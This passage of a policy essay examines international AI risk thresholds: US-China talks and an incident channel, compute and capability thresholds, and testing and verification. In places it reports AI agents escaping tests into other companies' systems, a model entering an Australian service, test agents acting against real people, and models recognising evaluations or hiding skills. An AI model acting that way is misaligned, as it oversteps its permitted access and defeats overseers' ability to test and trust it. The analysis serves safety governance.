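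Testing also matters to these countries because of their languages. The UN's Scientific Panel reported the day before the summit that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's summary of its brief. A model that refuses a request for virus-making instructions in English might therefore answer it in a creole. Countries where people speak those languages are well placed to find such failures, if they have the staff and computers. Guterres asked for comparable evaluations and shared terminology, according to Xinhua. Without those, a developer could easily dismiss a warning from a small country's test.

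### From Lima to Shenzhen

The United States and China have held most of their talks separately from these gatherings. Their first official meeting on AI risks took place in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words.

The Lima statement sets a red line on a use of AI, and it applies however capable the system is. Neither government offered a way to check the other's compliance. The statement showed that the two leaders could agree on a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons, perhaps because neither wanted a machine to decide whether to use those weapons anyway.

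The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden. Concern rose in both capitals after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented cyberattack capabilities in April 2026, and Donald Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to resume talks on AI safety. Two months later the governments had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in San Francisco that Washington should want the talks because they would show how China was developing AI, where it was failing and where it was vulnerable. This is a good argument for an American audience, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little in the talks.

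The first exchange took place in September during trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials from the two countries met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

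Their announcements differ in several ways:

- The name. China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese name does not reflect any such agreement.
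- The subject. China's statement covered AI's risks and benefits. The American side later added checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not list either topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
- The date. The White House said the dialogue would meet "by November", as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported, while China planned it for November.

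The difference over the name could affect which accidents are reported. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, but most people would take it to mean a system far beyond human ability. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an agreement on "super intelligence" does not cover an accident with an ordinary commercial model, and an American official would find it hard to object.

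The two governments agreed more closely on the channel. Both said they would set one up for AI-related incidents and promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement was a single page with little detail.

### Whether the November round took place

Expectations for the November talks were fairly high. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, named three directions for them in a post reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The first was to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what makes a risk "major" and which behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. The second was to settle which incidents a government must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. The third was to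 involve more countries.

Grading risks in this way would be the first step towards a shared threshold. On the related subject of testing, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also expected the Shenzhen meeting to bring shared testing methods and the alert channel closer.

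Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump used the visit to oppose global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

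Bessent's two phrases describe different promises. A rule for any military decision would cover a drone choosing its route, but a rule for major actions might cover only the start of an attack. He used the narrower phrase when he repeated the point. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. On either reading, it extends the Lima red line from nuclear weapons to other forces and does not apply to a commercial model that can teach virology.

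BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. This is a lone report from a minor outlet, and it does not include the text of any guardrail. Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it, and the report quotes no definition either.

Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue or a result from one. On October 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and its spokeswoman referred him to the "competent authorities", as Wallstreetcn reported. Two days before the summit there was still no date. Five days after the summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the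 next round as due in November. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or Washington may be counting the leaders' conversation as the round. Either way, the questions that Yuyuan Tantian listed have no public answers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the incident channel lacks

A warning system needs people to run it, a list of events that require a warning, and some understanding of what the recipient will do. EconoTimes points out that the two governments have announced none of these.

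Staffing is the first issue for the channel between the United States and China, because an alert about a fast-moving AI agent may be useful for only a few hours. The US Treasury secretary has spoken for the channel, and China's commerce ministry confirmed the first talks. Trade officials can pass on a message, but they would need specialists to judge whether an escaped agent could reach a power grid, and the authority to wake those specialists at night.

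The meaning of "incident" is harder, as a few cases show:

- An agent breaks out of a test and into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. If no Chinese system is affected, the United States might treat this as a domestic matter, while China might want to know that such agents exist.
- A model enters a third country's systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics, according to EconoTimes. Australia's prime minister disclosed this on September 23, as the Center on International Cooperation records. A channel between Washington and Beijing gives Australia no right to a warning.
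- A thief copies the weights of a frontier model. The American government might suspect China of the theft, and would then hesitate to report it to China.
- The company in the hypothetical case finds that its model doubles novices' success with a virus. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so on an ordinary reading there is no incident to report.

The last case shows how an incident channel differs from a capability threshold. Abiri also notes that a reporting mechanism applies only after something has happened, and argues that the governments should therefore next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. The governments could combine the two approaches by treating a test result above a certain level as a reportable event. A company might accept this more readily than a ban on release, because it would have to disclose some information but could still sell its system.

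The response to an alert is also undefined. A government that receives one might acknowledge it, ask for technical details, block traffic from certain servers or put its own cyber forces on guard. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes cites, compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. He warns that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An alert might even increase this risk. If American officials report that an agent has escaped and is probing Chinese networks, Chinese officials have to decide whether it escaped or was released deliberately.

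The United States and the Soviet Union solved a simpler version of this problem in 1988, when they agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before test launches of long-range ballistic missiles. They already had dedicated centres to send the messages. The event was easy to define, the deadline was exact, and each side could watch for the launch. Satellites cannot observe an AI model, so if China sent no notification, the US government could not easily tell whether there had been nothing to report.

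EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he expects distrust to slow even these. Recent events support his caution. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent praised the military understanding but described Chinese models as "dangerous" tools in cyberattacks.

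### Whether a small group should set the threshold

The usual argument for small groups is that they move faster, and they have agreed on statements quickly. The Seoul ministers agreed on their text six months after Bletchley, and the United States and China went from agreeing to talk to announcing a channel in four months, whereas a UNESCO recommendation would take about three years. But thirty months after Seoul, no group has produced a threshold value or a test, so keeping the group small has not been enough to complete the technical work.

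A better argument is that a threshold needs the states where the developers are. The record there is awkward:

| Text | United States | China | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Accepted | Not a member | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Accepted | Did not sign | Promise to identify thresholds |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Did not sign | Accepted | None |
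| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Accepted | Accepted | None |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Accepted | Accepted | None announced |

Only the Seoul statement mentions thresholds, and China did not sign it. The United States and China have accepted some of the same texts, but they have not yet agreed on any wording about thresholds. This may be partly chance, since the United States rejected the Paris statement for reasons that had little to do with capability thresholds.

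An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. Mistral, however, is French, and companies in the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Canada signed the Seoul commitments. If the two countries set a threshold that delayed releases, a developer elsewhere could release a similar model a few months later and take the customers. The two countries could press other governments to adopt the threshold, but those governments would have reason to resist a rule they had not helped to write.

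Mottley raised this objection about legitimacy when she said that small states often get no chance to share their perspective on rules that affect them. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI. These countries also have reason to suspect that two governments that own the strongest models might set a threshold that keeps those models from everyone else while their own defence ministries go on using them.

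A small state would still lose more from an outbreak than from a safety test written by other countries. It can fairly complain about access and cost, and a small group of states could address much of that complaint by publishing the test, letting any country run it, and paying for those that cannot afford to. The Bridgetown proposals on computing and training would then become part of the deal on a threshold.

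The Center on International Cooperation describes coalitions, the US-China deal and the UN's processes as three scales of activity that might eventually converge. Most plausibly, the United States and China would first define one test result that must be reported, probably in biology, where both have reason to fear the same terrorists. Coalition governments could then require the same test for access to their markets, as Macron suggests, and the UN could open the test to other countries. Both later steps depend on the first, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

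## Choosing what a threshold measures and where to set it

If the United States and China agreed to report one test result to each other, their negotiators would have to choose the test and the result at which reporting becomes mandatory. Lawmakers have mostly avoided that choice by basing thresholds on compute, while companies have tried to describe the dangerous abilities themselves.

### Counting the calculation

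To estimate a model's training compute, a developer needs two numbers: the model's parameters, which are the adjustable values inside it, and the tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 covers about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula also reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

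The larger model is over the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the AI Act presumes that it has "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue in the same notice that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

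The presumption concerns a model's rank rather than its danger. Suppose a developer in 2029 builds a model that can help a novice recover a virus as well as the best models of 2026 could. The model may be far behind the frontier by then, and its developer could argue that the presumption should therefore not apply.

The American figure is ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also use 10^26. The 400-billion-parameter model would stay under this threshold unless its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens or more.

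The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposes a band of 10^26 to 10^27 as an international reference, paired with demonstrated capabilities. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, points to figures near 10^26 in South Korea's rules, a Chinese standards framework and a draft bill in the US Congress. This similarity makes the number easier to agree on, but it is weak evidence that the number is right, since later drafters may have copied the American order.

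Proposals for international agreements vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which include figures. The strictest of those four would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and the loosest above 10^27, a thousandfold difference.

### Why a fixed compute line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less compute. Suppose that some ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that the requirement falls threefold a year. After three years it takes 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, and a model with that ability slips under the EU's line as well as the American one. The threefold rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

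| Assumed yearly fall | Compute needed after three years | Time until the ability needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1 year 3 months |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Published estimates cover this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a 2- to 6-fold improvement a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of 3- to 60-fold.

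The rate of algorithmic progress may also differ between developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that switching to the transformer model design and better balancing model size with data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more in larger training runs. If that is right, dangerous abilities will reach small developers more slowly than an average rate implies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress directly from test scores, but its data covered too narrow a range of training sizes to settle whether the rate depends on scale. Negotiators would do best to treat the rate as unknown and plan to revise the threshold often, as governments did with performance limits in computer export controls.

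The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed line becomes too strict for some models and too lax for others. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. Raising the line would spare the developers of unremarkable models but miss more of the small models that have acquired dangerous abilities. Lowering it to catch those, as *The Closing Window* says regulators must, would require the Commission to process many more harmless models. The Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text of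 July 27, 2026, still gives 10^25.

Training compute also doesn't account for what people do with a model after it is trained. Users can often get better results from the same model by letting it work for longer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no compute regime that imposes a duty when they do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two more gaps. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, and fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

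Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. By comparison, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter open model with less than $200 of compute.

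### How companies define dangerous abilities

OpenAI uses both kinds of line. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, relies on compute thresholds, but the company manages the most serious risks through OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines abilities instead. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared this framework with those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In simplified form, the thresholds are:

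| Ability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower line | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Biology, upper line | Significantly helps expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | None | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
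| Cyber | None | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened critical systems, using previously unknown flaws, without people |
| AI research | Doubles the pace of AI progress | Speeds up AI progress substantially | High: equals a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or works as a superhuman researcher |

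The entries for Anthropic come from versions of its policy in force between February and April 2026. Anthropic revised its upper biological threshold on May 26, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

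The lower biological lines describe nearly the same ability, which makes them the most promising basis for a shared threshold. The wording still leaves open what to compare the model with. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, whereas the mid-2025 trials compared novices who had a model with novices who had the internet at the time. The gap between these baselines grows as free models improve. If the comparison group can use last year's open model, each new model adds only a little, so novices could go from near-certain failure to regular success over several releases without any one model showing twofold uplift. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but is harder to test, because researchers can't give today's volunteers the internet of 2021.

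OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would already class the same model differently for cyber capabilities. Anterola and colleagues describe a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and set up a scheme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced the same month, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also High by OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic had dropped cyberattack from its list of thresholds in February, so the result triggered no requirements under its policy. Anthropic still chose to hold the model back from general release.

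The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Both models completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, but one completed the whole attack three times as often as the other. With ten attempts each, chance could easily produce a gap between 2 and 6 complete attacks, and Mythos Preview managed only 3 in an earlier evaluation.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum rule that would require stronger safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero, when tested with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The rule has to specify the budget because success rates rise with it, and tests have found no level at which they stop rising. The number of attempts matters just as much, because the researchers use a statistical lower bound on the success rate, and a single success puts that bound above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time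 would therefore trigger the rule in 40% of ten-attempt tests and 79% of thirty-attempt tests. The researchers want the number of attempts fixed in advance, and negotiators would have to argue about it as hard as about the threshold.

Vague wording causes trouble even for the company that wrote it. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading of its upper biological threshold, its Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help. It judged that this reading missed the danger it had in mind, treated Opus 4.7 as below the threshold, and rewrote the threshold a month later. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but a government that reinterprets a shared threshold after its own model has crossed it will look to its rivals as if it is cheating.

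When results are uncertain, companies have acted without waiting for proof. Anthropic provisionally declared its lower biological threshold crossed in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology later that year without definitive evidence. In the biggest such case, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI tightened security, monitored Astra's activity for risky actions and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. These steps were less than the halt to all further development that its framework prescribes at the Critical level, but OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had reached that level. A shared threshold would need a rule for cases where it is unclear whether a model has crossed it.

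### Converting ability into expected harm

A risk threshold would avoid arguments over wording by putting every ability on one scale. Anterola and colleagues try this for cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. They start from worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year and calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

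These figures are illustrative. The $500 billion starting figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the researchers chose many of the other inputs themselves, and they counted no benefit to defenders. Public access adds more than $10 billion even with the lowest starting figure, so the case against unrestricted release holds across that range. But the conclusion about access for vetted customers, the release decision that companies and governments are debating, changes with the inputs.

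The researchers found too little evidence to produce any number for biology. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the later, physical stages of making and using a weapon. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on how to model AI risk in general. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft can fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model. These difficulties support Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

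### What experts agree on

The largest body of expert opinion on these choices is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran with the OECD and which the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative hosts. They invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some.

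Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how it is set (1.54). They also wanted thresholds that governments can enforce (1.46) and that match across countries (1.14). They firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected ones set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people.

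The statement that some thresholds should use training compute had the widest spread of answers in the survey and averaged only 0.28. Participants agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Company respondents leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for closer examination (−0.17), while other respondents leaned in favour (0.79). Company respondents were also less keen to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50, against 1.33 for the others). They may know better how poorly compute predicts danger, or they may not want the extra scrutiny, but the survey does not show which explanation is right.

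Participants wanted additional safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold (1.23) and supported a pause if the company lacks adequate ones (0.83). They supported a pause more strongly for red lines (1.27), which the survey defined as abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Their average score was 0.00 on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable.

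The survey is a guide to what experts find reasonable, with some limits. Nearly half of those who gave a location were in the United States or the United Kingdom. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, so the questions may have made them seem more desirable than participants thought. The answers also date from late 2024, before the novice trials and the cyber results of 2026. Participants agreed on the qualities of a good threshold but not on its form, and about a third were neutral on whether it should be a number.

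### How many novices a trial needs

The hypothetical rule for the virus model requires safeguards if novices succeed at least twice as often with the model as without it. Suppose 10% succeed without it and 20% with it. Chance alone can produce a difference in a small trial, so the organisers have to recruit enough people to distinguish the two success rates.

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the model makes no difference, and want an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real effect. The number of people needed in each group is then:

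n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8] ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The trial needs about 200 people in each group, or 400 in all, and would still miss a real doubling one time in five.

Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices for eight weeks. A trial of the same length with 400 participants would take 3,200 participant-weeks. At an assumed $1,000 per participant-week for supervision, materials and pay, it would cost $3.2 million for one model and one set of tasks. The organiser would need three laboratories of similar capacity running at once, or three consecutive rounds taking almost six months in total. By comparison, SecureBio had 18 days between gaining access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its report.

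Harder tasks require larger trials. If the success rates in the two groups are 5% and 10%, as they might be for a procedure close to the real one, each group needs about 430 people, compared with about 80 if the rates are 20% and 40%. Organisers will therefore be tempted to choose easy tasks, which are weaker evidence of whether anyone could make a weapon.

Detecting a difference also doesn't show that the model doubles the success rate. Suppose the trial with 200 people in each group comes out exactly as expected, with 20 successes without the model and 40 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates is then about 1.2 to 3.3. The model almost certainly helps, but its true effect could be above or below a twofold threshold.

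The agreement would therefore have to specify who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must prove that uplift is at least twofold, this model would not need safeguards, and neither would most models that are only moderately over the threshold. This model would need them if the developer had to prove that uplift is below twofold. That burden would be heavy but manageable. For a model that gives no help at all, a trial with about 290 people in each group would have an 80% chance of meeting it.

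Developers will not run a trial with people for every release, and governments should not ask them to. Such trials are better used occasionally, to find out what score on a quick automated test corresponds to a dangerous amount of help. That score can then serve as the threshold for routine testing, whoever runs the test, until a new trial shows that it corresponds to a different amount of help.

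### The choices left to negotiators

A negotiator first has to decide whether to use one measure or several, and how to combine them. The Strategic Foresight Group's proposal pairs a compute band with demonstrated capabilities, and a model would have to meet both conditions. *AI risk thresholds*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations before the Paris summit, also combined the two in interim thresholds, which governments would refine over time. Requiring both keeps the number of regulated models small, but as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model can use too little compute to be covered. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would classify a model by its highest result on any measure, with compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". This catches such models but produces more false alarms. For biology and cyberattack, where a single missed model could do great damage,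 the second approach is safer, provided the first duty it triggers is light.

The next choice is how early to set the threshold. On the simulated network, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed no attacks in February 2026, and Mythos Preview completed most of its attempts two months later. A threshold of completing half of all attempts, for example, would have given no warning. The average number of steps rose from 11 to 16 between November and February, so an early threshold based on steps would have given governments some notice. But an early threshold also catches models that never become dangerous, and developers will resent it if the consequences are expensive.

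For that reason, a developer's duties should grow with the strength of the evidence. Crossing a compute line could require the developer to notify its government and run the quick tests, which is a small burden if the model turns out to be harmless. A high score on those tests could require safeguards, tighter security and a report to the other parties. Only a clear result at an upper capability line would justify stopping release or development. Most of the survey's participants would probably accept this order. OpenAI's August decision suggests adding a step for results that nobody can interpret yet, such as a short pause with a fixed end date while outside experts test the model.

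However carefully negotiators place a line, some will turn out to be wrong. Several signs would show it:

- Almost every new model crosses the line, and the notices lead to no further action. The EU's compute threshold is heading this way.
- Developers release a series of models just below it. They may be tailoring models to the test, and the parties should change the tasks before they move the value.
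- A model below the line contributes to a serious incident. One case might be bad luck, but several would mean that the line is too high or measures the wrong thing.
- The best models score near the maximum, as they do on Cybench, a hacking benchmark where the top score is about 93%. The test can then no longer tell a dangerous model from a more dangerous one.
- Developers keep reporting that they cannot tell which side of the line a model is on. Moving the value would not help, because the definition or the test is too imprecise.

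## Finding out that a threshold has been crossed, and responding

A developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result, and so does a government that wants its companies to succeed. A shared threshold therefore needs a tester that other countries will trust, one that can access models before release and is free to report what it finds.

### Public testers and their joint exercises

National institutes are the best candidates so far for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. Britain set up the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Both depend largely on developers agreeing to give them access to models.

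In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States linked their institutes in an international network. China was not a founding member. By July 2025, members had run three joint exercises:

- American, British and Singaporean experts led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. It covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.
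- Singapore led a test of two open models in ten languages, from French to Telugu and Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI models that graded the answers made mistakes that human reviewers caught.
- Nine members, without the United States, tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattack. They concentrated on how to run such tests, because the methods were so new, and not on how the models scored.

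These exercises are useful groundwork. The language results, for example, mean that a rule about how often a model refuses dangerous requests has to specify who counts the refusals. But no exercise measured how much a model could help with biological weapons or reached a conclusion about whether a model was too dangerous to release.

The American and British institutes came closer to that by working together. In late 2024 they tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and OpenAI's o1 for biological and cyberattack capabilities before release, and published reports on both models. The two governments have shared secrets for eighty years, so their success is weak evidence that the United States and China could do the same.

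Testers can also cause the kind of incident they are looking for. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which they had not been asked to do. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. If an international threshold had relied on AISI alone, no one would have been running its highest-risk cyber tests during the pause.

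### Why governments keep results secret

Publishing the results of biology and cyberattack tests can help attackers and show rivals which abilities worry a government. A full report on a cyber test might also reveal unrepaired flaws. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, and that model then scores well because it has seen the answers.

The United States is an extreme example of this secrecy. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result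 a licensing system in practice. In early November, the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Other countries can therefore see that the US government acts on what it learns, but not what level of ability makes it act. When a model goes on sale, an Australian official cannot tell whether it passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or was never tested. The 30-day limit is also too short for an eight-week laboratory trial with novices, unless the developer started it earlier.

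A shared threshold could work despite considerable secrecy if the parties decided beforehand what to disclose. They could publish the definition of the capability and whether each model has crossed the threshold, give scores to a few cleared experts from each country, and keep the test questions from everyone else. The experts would have to see enough to challenge a result, because a rival laboratory's claim that its model is below the threshold is not evidence by itself.

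### When a model recognises the test

Even an honest tester with full access can get a wrong result, because frontier models often suspect they are being tested. AISI ran alignment evaluations, which test how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do, on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

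A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought, so the figure alone does not show that suspicion made the model behave better. Testers also have very few unsuspecting runs to compare with. Suppose they run 500 scenarios, the model suspects nothing in 20 of them (4%), and it misbehaves in 3% of unsuspecting runs and never in the others. The chance that the testers see no misbehaviour at all is 0.97^20, or about 54%, even though the model would misbehave in 3% of real uses if it never suspected a test there.

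The 3% is invented, but the problem affects any threshold for escape from human control, because the danger there depends mostly on how the model uses its abilities. Thresholds for biology and cyberattack are less affected. To appear below one of these, a model would have to hide a skill rather than just behave well, and testers can train it further on similar tasks to bring the skill out. They can also read the reasoning text a model writes as it works, though AISI warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

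A developer that wants to stay below a threshold has no reason to look hard for hidden abilities in its model. The agreement should therefore set a minimum amount of further training and computing time for testers to spend trying to bring out those abilities, and require proof that they did so. A low score without that proof should not count as a result.

### How one state could check another

Chinese and American officials have little reason to take the word of each other's institutes. The most detailed public plan for checking compliance without relying on trust comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under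 which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of more capable general AI. This goes far beyond a threshold for safeguards, but any agreement that limits training would need similar checks.

The draft's limits, which MIRI's *Summary* sets out article by article, are low by the standards of 2026:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
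| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training (further training of a finished base model) | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier compute example took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or 36 times the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train new ones with that much compute.

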